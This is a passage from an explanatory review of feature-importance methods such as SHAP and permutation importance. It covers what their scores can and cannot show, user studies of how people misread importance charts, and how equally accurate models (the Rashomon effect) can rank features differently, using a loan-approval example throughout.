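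So the first experiment is good evidence against the common reading of a positive score, but weaker evidence that the scores contained no usable information about direction. The theorem doesn't have this limitation because it covers every rule, including rules that use the applicant's values and the baseline.

### When scores do reveal how the output changes

Linear models are the easiest exception. Suppose an applicant earns 10,000 below the average and the SHAP value for income is −0.04. If the officer knows the model is linear, she can divide the score by the difference from the average and learn that each additional 1,000 raises the output by 0.004. This works unless the applicant's income is exactly average, as in the second one-feature example.

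Very small changes are another exception, provided the user has gradients rather than SHAP values. In the first one-feature example, the gradient at −2 is −4, which correctly shows that the output falls as the feature rises. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in a small enough neighbourhood, a gradient can perfectly distinguish a nearly flat model from one that changes appreciably. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still fail there because their scores depend on cases far away. However, a gradient doesn't show how far a feature can move before the gradient stops predicting the output well. A rise in income large enough to matter to an applicant may be well beyond that point.

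A user who can run the model can check more directly by entering a different income and seeing what happens to the prediction.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) defends SHAP by relying on many scores rather than one. It objects that the impossibility theorems concern a whole neighbourhood, while a single SHAP value describes only a point. In an additive model, which adds up a separate function of each feature, the SHAP values for many cases trace out those functions. In the first one-feature example, the scores for the five baseline cases are +2, −1, −2, −1 and +2. Plotted against the feature, they form a U, which shows that the output falls as the feature rises from −2.

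Interactions between features are a greater problem for this approach. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) shows that any model can be split into functions of single features and of groups of features, and that SHAP values are weighted sums of these functions. A feature's score therefore mixes its own effect with its share of the joint effects. *InstaSHAP* argues that interactions are SHAP's true limitation, and that the impossibility theorems cannot reveal it because they change only one feature at a time.

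*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives a medical example in which a plot of SHAP values against age slopes upwards across patients, suggesting that predicted risk rises with age. But for one of the patients in the plot, increasing age while holding everything else fixed lowers the prediction. Users can read such a plot as showing the effect of changing a feature only if the feature's SHAP value hardly depends on the other features.

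### How much a worst-case theorem matters in practice

Bilodeau and colleagues accept that training might produce models with enough structure for the scores to be useful. Their theorem shows that the scores come with no guarantee, but not how often they will mislead. The theorem still holds for models whose output can change only at a limited rate, so the counterexamples don't need to have outputs that change abruptly.

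They also prove a result about averages for a family of models much too simple to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The simplest version uses the models $az^2 - z$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a case at $z = 1$, where the output is rising if $a$ is greater than 0.5. For a baseline with an average of zero and an average square between 0.5 and 1, the SHAP value is positive only if $a$ exceeds a cut-off that is greater than 2. If $a$ lies between 0.5 and that cut-off, the SHAP value is negative even though the output is rising.

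The sign of the score is wrong between 29% and 31% of the time. This is hardly any better than ignoring the score and always answering "falls", which would be wrong 31% of the time. With higher powers of $z$ in place of $z^2$, the sign can be wrong up to half the time.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They start with all the models the user considers possible that match the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models are less flexible as a group than the original set, as measured by how well they can fit random labels.

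Whether SHAP passes this test depends on what the user already knows. Decision trees reach a prediction through a series of questions about the features, and SHAP explanations of them are informative only if the user knows a limit on the number of questions. SHAP explanations also aren't informative for additive models built from trees of unlimited depth, which qualifies the defence in *InstaSHAP*. If the model can jump up and down between the plotted cases, a smooth-looking plot of SHAP values doesn't show what happens there.

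Günther and colleagues conclude that users can't deduce "any tangible information" from local explanations unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a nonzero exact SHAP value from the version that breaks correlations means the model uses the feature, however complex the model is. Their measure doesn't count this fact as informative because the models that remain possible are no less flexible.

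Many lenders use fairly simple models, and scores can reveal a good deal about those. But the officer's display doesn't show whether her model is a linear formula or a large neural network, so she can't tell how much to infer from a score.

A user also needs to know which output the importance scores describe. Many models compute a total and then convert it into a probability. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) gives a case in which a feature's Shapley value is zero for the total but positive for the probability, even though the model and the input are the same. The values differ because the conversion is nonlinear, so averaging the probabilities gives a different result from converting the average total into a probability.

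### Direction and interaction in global charts

Global charts leave out even more than local scores, because they summarise many cases in one number per feature. The table gives the probability of repayment predicted by three models. The first is the model from the earlier hand calculation, and the other two use the same two yes-or-no features. A quarter of applicants fall into each of the four combinations of these features.

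| Applicant | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Late payments only | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| High debt only | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Both problems | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Average absolute SHAP value, late payments | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average absolute SHAP value, high debt | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

All three models have the same importance chart. In the first model, late payments lower the prediction by 0.20 if the applicant has little debt and by 0.40 if the applicant has a lot. In the second, they always lower it by 0.30. If the bank approves everyone with a predicted probability of at least 0.5, it refuses the same applicants under both of these models, so their accuracy is the same too. The officer cannot tell from the accuracy figure or the chart which of the two she is using, even though a clean payment record would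 raise an applicant's prediction by a different amount in each.

The third model reverses both effects and favours applicants with both problems. If late payers do default more often, it will make many mistakes, so a high accuracy figure would be evidence that the officer has a different model. This check works only for features whose effect she already knows. She may not know whether a larger loan should make repayment more or less likely, and the chart doesn't show which way the model treats it. Permutation importance doesn't show this either, because it measures only lost accuracy.

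Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) use an extreme example of interaction in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. Two features are independent coin flips, and the outcome is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither feature alone gives any information about the outcome, but together they determine it. Shuffling either one lowers a perfect model's accuracy from 100% to 50%, so each gets an importance of 0.50. The two scores add up to 1.00, although a model with neither feature would lose only 0.50 in accuracy. A reader who treated the scores as separate contributions to accuracy would count the same loss twice.

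### From the model to the outcome

Ewald and colleagues also show that a model can rely on a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose one feature is an exact copy of another, neither is related to the outcome, and the model predicts the first minus the second, which is always zero. Shuffling one of them raises the average squared error from 1 to 3, so that feature gets an importance of 2. The score correctly shows that the model relies on the feature, but the error rises only because shuffling creates combinations that never occur in the data.

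A good model can have good reason to rely on a feature that is unrelated to the outcome it predicts. Suppose reported income consists of regular pay plus a one-off bonus, and only regular pay affects repayment. A model given both reported income and the bonus can subtract one from the other, which improves its predictions even though the bonus alone doesn't help predict who will repay. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance all give suppressors nonzero scores.

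A feature with zero importance may still be related to the outcome. The model may have failed to learn the relationship, or the feature may affect only how widely outcomes vary, which doesn't help a model predict the average outcome.

Importance scores also don't measure causal effects. Losing a job can lead to late payments and then to default. If the model already uses late payments, the job loss may add nothing to its predictions and score near zero, even though keeping the job would have prevented the default. In one of the simulations by Raskutti and colleagues, a hidden factor drives both the features and the outcome, so every feature helps predict the outcome, but changing any of them would not affect it.

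Raskutti and colleagues argue that "importance" covers several different questions, such as whether a feature is associated with the outcome, whether it adds information to the other features, whether the model's output depends on it, and whether it causes the outcome. The answers can coincide. For instance, if a feature's values are assigned at random, it is associated with the outcome only if it has a causal effect, but this doesn't apply to the incomes in a bank's data because they aren't assigned at random.

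Strong correlation between features is a problem even when a user only wants to rank them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no method can then produce a ranking that is faithful, stable and complete (ranking every feature) at once.

### Which inferences hold

The table covers exact scores, without the sampling error that real calculations add. "SHAP value" means the version that breaks correlations.

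| What the user sees | What she infers | Does it follow? | Condition or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero permutation importance | The model uses the feature | Yes | Shuffling an ignored feature changes no predictions |
| Nonzero SHAP value | The model uses the feature | Yes | An ignored feature always gets zero |
| All the SHAP values for one case | Their sum is the prediction minus the average prediction | Yes | This is completeness |
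| Positive SHAP value | Raising the feature would raise the output | Only under conditions | True of a linear model if the value is above average; $z^2$ at −2 is a counterexample |
| Positive gradient | A small increase would raise the output | Only under conditions | The increase must be small enough, and how small depends on the model |
| SHAP values that rise with a feature across many cases | Raising the feature would raise the output for a given case | Only under conditions | The scores must hardly depend on other features, and the model must not change sharply between the plotted cases |
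| Nonzero permutation importance | The feature is associated with the outcome | Only under conditions | Among cases with the same outcome, the feature must be independent of the others |
| Zero permutation importance | The feature is unrelated to the outcome | Only under conditions | The model must predict probabilities as well as possible, and the feature must be independent of the others, both overall and among cases with the same outcome |
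| Zero SHAP value | Changing the feature would not change the output | No | $f(z) = z$ at the average |
| Zero permutation importance, measured by accuracy | The model ignores the feature | No | Shuffling may correct as many predictions as it spoils |
| Two identical global charts | The two models treat applicants alike | No | The three loan models |
| A long bar | Changing the feature would change the outcome | No | A hidden factor may drive both |

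## What readers of an importance chart take it to say

The loan officer can conclude from the long bar for late payments that the model relies on them. But she may also wrongly think the bar shows whether late payments raise or lower the predicted chance of repayment.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice such limits. They distinguish stated information, which a reader can work out from an explanation alone, from unspecified information, which is relevant to the explanation but nobody could work out from it. The officer's chart shows that late payments matter more than income, which is stated information, but not the direction of either effect, which is unspecified.

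### What 200 people read into four explanations

The participants were 200 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. Of these, 79% said they knew little or nothing about machine-learning algorithms. The participants all read about a model that uses seven features, such as glucose level, age and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether a person's risk of a chronic disease is high or low. For 101 participants the model was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. For the other 99 it was a decision tree. Both models are simple enough for researchers to check an explanation against the model, so unfaithful explanations can't account for the participants' mistakes.

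Each participant saw four explanations in random order, each presented as being about a different disease and patient. After each explanation, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement was about information given in the explanation and was either true or false. The other was about information the explanation didn't specify, so the right answer was always "cannot infer".

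One true statement about the decision tree's importance chart was that the model used only three features and that insulin did not affect its predictions. A feature's score here comes from the splits the tree makes on it, so a score of zero supports that conclusion. The statement about information the chart does not specify was that increasing someone's BMI and age would increase the predicted risk, since the bars show how much BMI and age matter but not in which direction.

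| Explanation | What it showed | A statement nobody could judge from it | Right about stated information | Right about unspecified information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance chart | How much each feature mattered to the model overall | Raising BMI and age would raise the predicted risk | 68% | about 20% |
| Decision surface | A map of how one patient's prediction changes with two features | Those two features matter most for this patient | 85% | about 24% |
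| Counterfactual | The smallest change that would reverse one patient's prediction | The two features it mentions matter most for this patient | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | The whole formula or tree | Blood pressure matters most for this patient | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures come from the coefficients of Xuan and colleagues' regression. Someone guessing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so readers of importance charts did worse than chance on questions about unspecified information.

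Part of the reason is that people were reluctant to answer "cannot infer". They chose it for an average of 1.9 of the eight questions, although it was the right answer to four. That reluctance doesn't explain why they correctly chose it about twice as often for counterfactuals as for importance charts. The wording of the questions might explain the difference, since each explanation had its own statements and each participant judged only one statement about unspecified information per explanation. The ranking of the four explanations is therefore less certain than the gap between stated and unspecified information, which appeared for all four.

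Xuan and colleagues randomly picked the two features shown on the decision surfaces from those that the model used, yet most participants mistakenly accepted that these were the most influential. They seem to have assumed that whatever an explanation displays must matter most.

Participants rated the importance chart and the decision surface as easier to understand than the other two explanations, and they did better on stated information with those two. But participants who scored well on stated information did no better on unspecified information than those who scored badly, so reading the bars correctly didn't stop people from reading too much into them.

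Confidence was also a poor guide to whether readers were right about unspecified information. Among readers of importance charts, those who wrongly judged the unspecified statement to be true or false were more confident than those who correctly said "cannot infer". The same was true for model architecture, but there was no clear difference for the other two explanations. The least confident quarter of participants chose "cannot infer" 1.95 times on average, hardly more than everybody else, which suggests that the pattern reflects overconfidence rather than unsure people choosing that answer. On stated information, people who were right were more confident than those who were wrong. A reader's confidence is therefore some evidence that she has ranked the bars correctly, but not that she is right about anything the chart doesn't show.

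### Answers from common sense

Participants who thought that a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk of diabetes may have been relying on their own knowledge that obesity is a risk factor, not on the chart. The model may well have treated obesity as a risk factor too. Their belief about the model would then be true, and their only mistake would be to think that the chart supported it.

Readers who use common sense to fill in the direction of a feature's effect are making a mistake, but it is harmless as long as the model has learned the sensible relationship. If the model has learned the opposite, the bar is just as long, so they will wrongly believe the model has learned the sensible relationship when they most need to know what it does.

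Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, found the same habit among readers of local SHAP values, which do have a sign. Their two experiments, with 546 participants in total, used a model that predicts Boston house prices from 12 features, such as crime rate and number of rooms. Two questions asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. This can't be determined from SHAP values alone, but 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, for instance that more crime makes a house cheaper, and so confused the housing market with the model.

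The main purpose of the experiments was to compare three ways of drawing the same SHAP values:

- A bar chart has one bar per feature, pointing right for a positive value and left for a negative one.
- A waterfall plot places the bars end to end, so that they lead step by step from the average prediction to the prediction for this house.
- A force plot packs all the values into a single strip, where positive and negative contributions push against each other from two sides.

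Each participant saw two of the three types, for different houses, and answered nine questions about each. Two questions asked which features mattered most, four were about positive and negative effects, and three were about combining the contributions of several features. In the first experiment, with 267 people, the regression estimates imply that a typical reader of the bar chart correctly answered about 87% of the questions about the most important features, but only about 44% of those about positive and negative effects and 49% of those about combined contributions. Part of the low score on effects comes from the two questions about increasing a feature, which nearly everybody answered in a way the chart could not support.

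People who saw a waterfall plot first did no better than those who saw a bar chart first, even on questions about combined contributions, which waterfall plots are designed to show. People did worse with force plots, mostly when they saw one first. For the second experiment, with 279 people, Collaris and colleagues changed features of the waterfall and force plots that they thought might be confusing, such as the waterfall's bottom-to-top order. These changes made no notable difference, and the researchers tentatively recommend plain bar charts.

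The result makes sense if the main difficulty lies in the scores rather than in how they are drawn. A better chart can help readers find the largest score or add two scores together, but they still can't learn from it what would happen to the prediction if the crime rate rose, because the scores don't contain that information.

### From single cases to the whole model

Over a year, the officer might see SHAP values for hundreds of applicants and form an idea of how the model works in general. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, 2021) tested how accurate such ideas are. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict loan defaults from seven features. It was 83% accurate.

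Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risk of default for each. Red or blue shading showed whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, and by how much, according to its SHAP value. They could also load other requests, or make up an applicant and see what the model predicted. This gave them much more information than a static chart does. A researcher supervised 40 participants by video call, and another 107 took part online on their own.

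After exploring the table for up to ten minutes, participants described in writing how the model worked and then took an eight-question test. In six questions, they placed an applicant's predicted risk in one of five ranges. In the other two, they chose which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Guessing would give 1.9 right answers on average. The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so both had learned something about the model but still got most answers wrong.

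The online participants had expected to do better on the test. On a scale from one to seven, they rated their understanding at an average of 4.3 after seeing the predictions without any explanation, 4.8 after seeing the SHAP values, and 3.6 after learning their test results. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand how a bicycle or a crossbow works, for example, until someone asks them to explain it.

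Chromik and colleagues did not test participants before showing them the SHAP values, so their study can't show whether the values made people better at predicting the model's output. It does show that people's sense of understanding the model better was a poor guide to how well they would predict its output.

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest where the errors came from. One soon decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of the other features, then found a request that contradicted this. All six realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some remembered a rule based on two features, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that a third feature, such as gender, also mattered. Others assumed that having more dependents must always move the prediction in the same direction,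 and called the model illogical when it didn't.

These are reasonable ways to learn from examples, but because features interact, two applicants with the same number of dependents can have quite different SHAP values for that feature. Participants told Chromik and colleagues that they found it hard to tell whether an unusual case revealed a general rule or was an exception.

### Professional data scientists

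People who build models for a living can make these mistakes too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with income data from the 1994 US census. Each had a model that was about 90% accurate and one of two tools for explaining it, either the SHAP software or an additive model that comes with its own charts.

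Kaur and colleagues had prepared six problems for the participants to find. In one, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, as careless analysts sometimes do with missing values. The chart for age then had a spike at 38. Only four of the 11 participants expressed any suspicion about it. One of the others said the age of 38 seemed to have the most positive influence on income, and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The chart described the model correctly, but this participant took it as a fact about people's incomes.

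On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data, models and tools. Everyone had access to a tutorial on the tool. When asked what the score axis represented, only 5.6% described it accurately for local charts and 1.9% for global charts. About half got the global axis wrong, and nearly all the rest repeated the axis title. A common mistake was thinking the scores were the model's predictions.

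This was a strict test, because someone who answers "SHAP value" may know more than that, and a reader can rank the bars correctly without knowing their units. The survey shows that very few of the data scientists could explain what the numbers mean, but it doesn't show that they can't read importance charts. A reader who doesn't know what the numbers mean has little chance of working out which conclusions they support.

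Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names for about half the participants, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they paid some attention to what the charts showed. But they found the explanations just as reasonable as the other participants did, and were just as ready to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, about two thirds leaned towards deploying it. One participant with rearranged names wrote that the charts "help you infer reasonable things about the model" and explained why the features made sense.

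The main way a reader could notice the swap was by knowing which features ought to matter for income, and people can think of a plausible reason for almost any ranking, so it would be unfair to call missing it careless. If an explanation is as easy to make up for the false chart as for the true one, having an explanation is no evidence that the chart is faithful.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, compared how expert and novice data scientists used SHAP to explore data on Titanic passengers. They classed 12 participants as experts and 11 as novices, based on a test of AI knowledge and an interview. All 23 were aged 21 to 30, so even the experts were fairly early in their careers.

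The novices correctly answered 80.9% of ten questions about the data and the model, and the experts 74.2%. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the experts read the charts better. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. Naqvi and colleagues think the novices did well because they studied the charts closely, while the experts skimmed them. The novices also spent a larger share of the session on the SHAP tutorial, 12% against 9%.

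The two groups differed more in how they interpreted the charts. Novices tended to treat SHAP as the truth about the data. One mistakenly remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, and thought this fitted the prediction for an individual passenger, so one chart seemed to confirm the other. Another cited a plot as showing that women were more likely to survive, which was true on the Titanic.

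Experts were more suspicious and often wrote their own code to check SHAP's output, but some were unsure how the values are calculated. One could not tell whether a value of −0.86 was a slope, which it is not. Several experts also noticed patterns that came from odd data points or from overfitting, where a model learns accidents of its training data, and blamed SHAP. Only two recognised that the problem lay in the data or the model and that SHAP had helped to reveal it.

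These experts made the opposite error to the data scientist in Kaur and colleagues' study who saw the spike at 38. In both cases, the chart accurately showed a flawed model. The data scientist took the pattern to be true of the world, while the experts stopped trusting the chart. Both missed a fault in the model that the chart could have helped them find.

### What training improves

Technical training seems to help mostly with stated information. In Xuan and colleagues' study, people with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics correctly answered an average of 2.74 of the four questions about stated information, compared with 2.46 for everyone else, but they had no clear advantage on unspecified information. General education helped slightly with both. Each step up a five-level scale, from leaving school early to a graduate degree, was associated with 0.17 more correct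 answers to the four questions about unspecified information.

In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people who had used machine learning for longer, or for whom it was a larger part of their daily work, read the charts more accurately. More experienced people and more accurate readers were also less willing to deploy the model, which was the better judgement given the faults in the data. The survey can't show that experience caused this caution.

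Collaris and colleagues found no such benefit. When they combined the results of their two experiments, people who said they knew more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly worse. People rated their own knowledge, though, which weakens this as evidence against a benefit from expertise. Naqvi and colleagues had also tried a self-rating scale but dropped it because almost everyone rated themselves highly.

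None of the five studies compared people who had a tutorial with people who did not, so they don't show how much a tutorial helps. But they suggest that describing what a chart shows is not enough. Xuan and colleagues told participants that the importance chart "shows how important each biomarker is overall" and that higher values meant more important factors. Both statements are correct, but readers would not learn from them that the chart omits the direction of the effect.

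Asking people to explain the model in their own words sometimes made them more realistic about how well they understood it. After writing their descriptions, 48% of Chromik and colleagues' supervised participants lowered the rating of their own understanding, compared with 25% of the online participants. The supervised group had also spent an average of 10.9 minutes writing, compared with 6.7 for the online group. Test results had a stronger effect on the online group, where 67% lowered their rating after seeing them. Most participants in both groups said the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding, and one wanted to go through it several times. But Chromik and colleagues did not test anyone again, so the feedback may have made people more modest about their understanding without making them better at predicting the model.

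## Choosing between equally accurate models whose importance scores differ

Suppose the bank is replacing the loan officer's model and the developers offer her two candidates. Both are 85% accurate on the same 400 cases, but income has the longest bar in one model's importance chart and late payments have the longest bar in the other's. Both charts can be correct, because each describes a different model.

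### Two identical features

In the simplest example, two features always have the same value. Suppose applicants state their income on a form ($x_1$), the bank confirms it from payslips ($x_2$), and the two figures agree in every past record. The bank wants to predict an outcome that equals income plus random noise, and it has rescaled income to have mean 0 and variance 1.

A model that predicts $x_1$, a model that predicts $x_2$ and a model that predicts $(x_1+x_2)/2$ will all make the same prediction for every case in the data. Any measure of accuracy will therefore rate them equally. Their permutation importance, measured as the rise in average squared error, is very different:

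| Model | Importance of stated income | Importance of confirmed income |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shuffling stated income raises the first model's error by 2, because the squared difference between two unrelated people's incomes averages 2. Shuffling moves the third model's prediction only half as far, so its squared error rises a quarter as much.

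The model $wx_1 + (1-w)x_2$ makes the same predictions for any number $w$, but its importance scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $2w^2$ and $2(1-w)^2$. With $w = 3$, for example, they are 18 and 8. By choosing $w$, a developer could produce any ratio between the two scores without changing the accuracy.

Each chart accurately describes its own model. The first model does ignore confirmed income. But no chart can show which of the two figures matters for repayment, because the data contain no applicant for whom they differ. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't help.

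SHAP values that break correlations have the same problem. For an applicant whose income is one unit above average, the SHAP values for stated income are 1, 0 and 0.5 under the three models. SHAP values that keep correlations are 0.5 for each feature under all three models, so the disagreement disappears, but only because the first model's chart now shows a nonzero value for a feature that the model doesn't use.

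The choice of model still matters for future applicants. If an applicant states an income two units above average but their payslips show an average income, the three models predict 2, 0 and 1. A bank worried about exaggerated incomes should prefer the second model, but it cannot learn this from the accuracy figure.

### The Rashomon set

Many real features are correlated, so developers can often choose among many models that are about equally accurate. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people agree on the facts of a crime but give very different accounts of it.

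In Breiman's main example, a statistician wants to predict an outcome from the best five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and many of them usually give an error within 1% of the lowest. Any two of Breiman's three example equations share only one variable. In Breiman's experiments, removing a random 2% or 3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. Training a small neural network 100 times from random starting points led to 32 distinct solutions, again with about the same test error.

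The Rashomon set consists of all the models of a given class whose error is within a small tolerance of the best. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the class, $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ and $L^*$ is the lowest error in the class, then

$$R_\epsilon = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon\}$$

If the best loan model is 85% accurate and the tolerance $\epsilon$ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is at least 84% accurate.

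One point is only four of the 400 test cases, and a lead that small could easily be due to chance.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on the subject, proposes a broader definition, under which two models belong to the same set only if they perform similarly on every measure that matters for the choice. This would separate the lenient and strict loan models discussed earlier, which were both 85% accurate but could earn the bank very different amounts. The review also distinguishes conflicting predictions from conflicting explanations, since two models can have either without the other.

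The Rashomon effect is a serious obstacle to learning how the world works from a well-fitting model. According to Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, it implies that modellers could not determine which model generated the data.

### Four models of one equation

In a simulation, unlike in lending, researchers know what generated the data. Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *Performance is not enough*, simulated an outcome from the equation

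$$y = \sin\left(\frac{3x_1 + x_2}{5}\right) + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of one third. The data also included a third feature, $x_3$, which has no place in the equation. All three features are normally distributed, and each pair has a correlation of 0.9.

Biecek and colleagues trained four kinds of model on 1,000 cases and tested them on separate data. All four had an $R^2$ of 0.729, meaning they accounted for about 73% of the variation in the outcome, and a root mean squared error of 0.354. The researchers named the models the Rashomon quartet.

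| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equation | Three times the weight of $x_2$ | Raises $y$ over most of its range | Absent |
| Linear model | Most important, with a coefficient over three times that of $x_2$ | Second | Small negative effect, not statistically significant |
| Decision tree | The only feature used | Unused | Unused |
| Random forest | Twice as important as each of the others | Positive effect | Positive effect |
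| Neural network | As important as $x_2$ | As important as $x_1$ | An effect that changes direction |

The models differ because they handle correlated features differently. A decision tree splits on whichever feature helps most at that point. This tree was limited to three levels of splits, and every split used $x_1$. A random forest chooses each split from a random selection of features, so it often uses $x_3$ when $x_1$ isn't available.

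The tree is right about whether $x_3$ matters, the linear model is roughly right, and the other two models are wrong. For $x_2$, the tree is the most misleading of the four. Every model is wrong about at least one feature, and their identical accuracy scores don't show which features each one gets wrong.

The true equation would score slightly better than any of them, with an $R^2$ of about 0.76 and an error of 0.333, all of it from noise. Anyone who knew that best possible score could tell that all four models had missed something. A bank doesn't know the best possible score for its own borrowers, so it can't tell whether its model's errors come from noise or from a bad model.

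Biecek and colleagues adjusted the equation and the correlations by hand over a few dozen attempts, then went through about a thousand random versions of the training data until the models' accuracy scores agreed to the third decimal place. The quartet proves that equally accurate models can rank features very differently, but because it took so much searching to find, it isn't evidence of how often they do. The exact tie is not essential, since models that differed in the second decimal place would leave a user with much the same problem.

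They also give an exactly solvable example with a single feature $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. For a certain curve, the best straight line through zero ($y = 1.27x$) and the best single step (−0.73 below zero, +0.73 above) have the same average squared error, about 0.041. Shuffling $x$ raises both errors by the same amount, 1.07. Like the loan models discussed earlier, the two therefore have the same importance chart, even though raising $x$ from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the line's prediction by about 0.76 and doesn't change the step's prediction.

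### How often models with matching predictions disagree

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) measured disagreement on 24 real datasets from fields such as credit, medicine and criminal justice. For each dataset, the study trained four models built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and one linear model (logistic regression). It trained each model with three different random seeds, for 360 models in total.

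The study compared explanations only for test cases where all five models predicted the same outcome, 68.3% of cases on average. For each of these cases, it calculated every model's SHAP values and compared the feature rankings of each pair of models, making 93,510 comparisons. It measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. It counted a correlation below 0.5 as substantial disagreement.

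By that standard, 35.4% of the comparisons showed substantial disagreement, and in 18.0% the correlation was below 0.3. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The study calls this an "explanation lottery" because the reasons a person receives depend on which model the developers happened to choose.

On census data about income, for instance, the highest-ranked features tended to be marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. When both models made the same prediction about a person, an auditor looking for sex discrimination would have seen a warning sign only in the logistic regression's explanation.

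The 35.4% figure depends on several choices. Rank correlation gives as much weight to the order of unimportant features as to the order of important ones, and one of the datasets has 856 features. The study also checked the top three features and found at least one difference in 76.8% of comparisons. This test is strict because it counts a swap between third and fourth place as a difference. Only 8.0% of comparisons had no top-three feature in common.

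A worked example in the study shows how hard it is to judge what a given correlation means. It reports a correlation of 0.30 between two explanations of one defendant's risk score. The two lists of scores printed beside it both rank prior convictions and age in the top two, but in opposite orders. The rank correlation between these lists is about 0.66, which would not count as substantial disagreement.

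The models also differed in accuracy. XGBoost averaged 82.7% accuracy and logistic regression 79.2%, so a Rashomon set with a tolerance of one or two percentage points would exclude the linear model. Their explanations may differ partly because XGBoost captured patterns that the linear model missed.

The study calculated SHAP values with one algorithm for the tree-based models and another for logistic regression. Algorithms can treat correlated features differently, and in the example of the two incomes, that difference alone changed the scores. When the study applied LIME to every model on five datasets, the gap in average correlation between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs was 0.08, compared with 0.26 for SHAP on all 24 datasets. The study attributes the smaller gap to LIME approximating every model with a linear one. This is plausible, but using one algorithm for all the models might also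 have contributed.

### Matching labels and matching functions

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* concludes that the hypothesis class, meaning the kind of model, causes the disagreement. It supports this with a theorem that if the true relationship involves an interaction between features, tree-based models with matching predictions will agree with each other more than with linear models, and the gap will not vanish however much data the developers collect.

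The first half of the proof shows that two tree-based models that give the same labels ("will repay" or "will default") on more and more data must end up computing the same function. SHAP values depend only on the function, so their SHAP values must become the same too. The second half shows that a tree-based model's SHAP values reflect the interaction, which a linear model's cannot.

The first half of the argument does not depend on the models being tree-based. If matching labels were enough to make two models the same function, a tree-based model and a linear model with matching labels would also have the same SHAP values, and there would be no gap. The second half avoids this result by using the score that a linear model computes before assigning a label. Scores can differ when labels match, but this is also true of two tree-based models, so the first half fails.

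Two simple linear models show how much models can differ even when they predict the same labels. Both predict repayment if its estimated probability is at least 0.5, and applicants are split equally among four groups.

| Applicant | First model | Second model | Label from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.60 | 0.60 | Will repay |
| High debt only | 0.45 | 0.25 | Will default |
| Late payments only | 0.25 | 0.45 | Will default |
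| Both problems | 0.10 | 0.10 | Will default |

The models give the same label to every possible applicant. But for an applicant with neither problem, the first model's SHAP values are +0.175 for the clean payment record and +0.075 for the low debt. In the second model these values are swapped, so the features rank in the opposite order, even though the models belong to the same class and the features do not interact.

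If SHAP values were calculated for the label instead of the probability (counting "will repay" as 1 and "will default" as 0), both features would get +0.375 under both models. The two models compute the same labels from the same features, so their exact SHAP values for the labels must match. The SHAP values differ only for the probabilities, because the models assign different probabilities.

Matching predictions therefore don't guarantee matching importance scores. Two models that both predict "will repay" may have given it probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99. Even if their probabilities match for every real applicant, their SHAP values may differ, because SHAP values calculated by breaking correlations between features also depend on the model's output for combinations of features that never occur, as with the two incomes.

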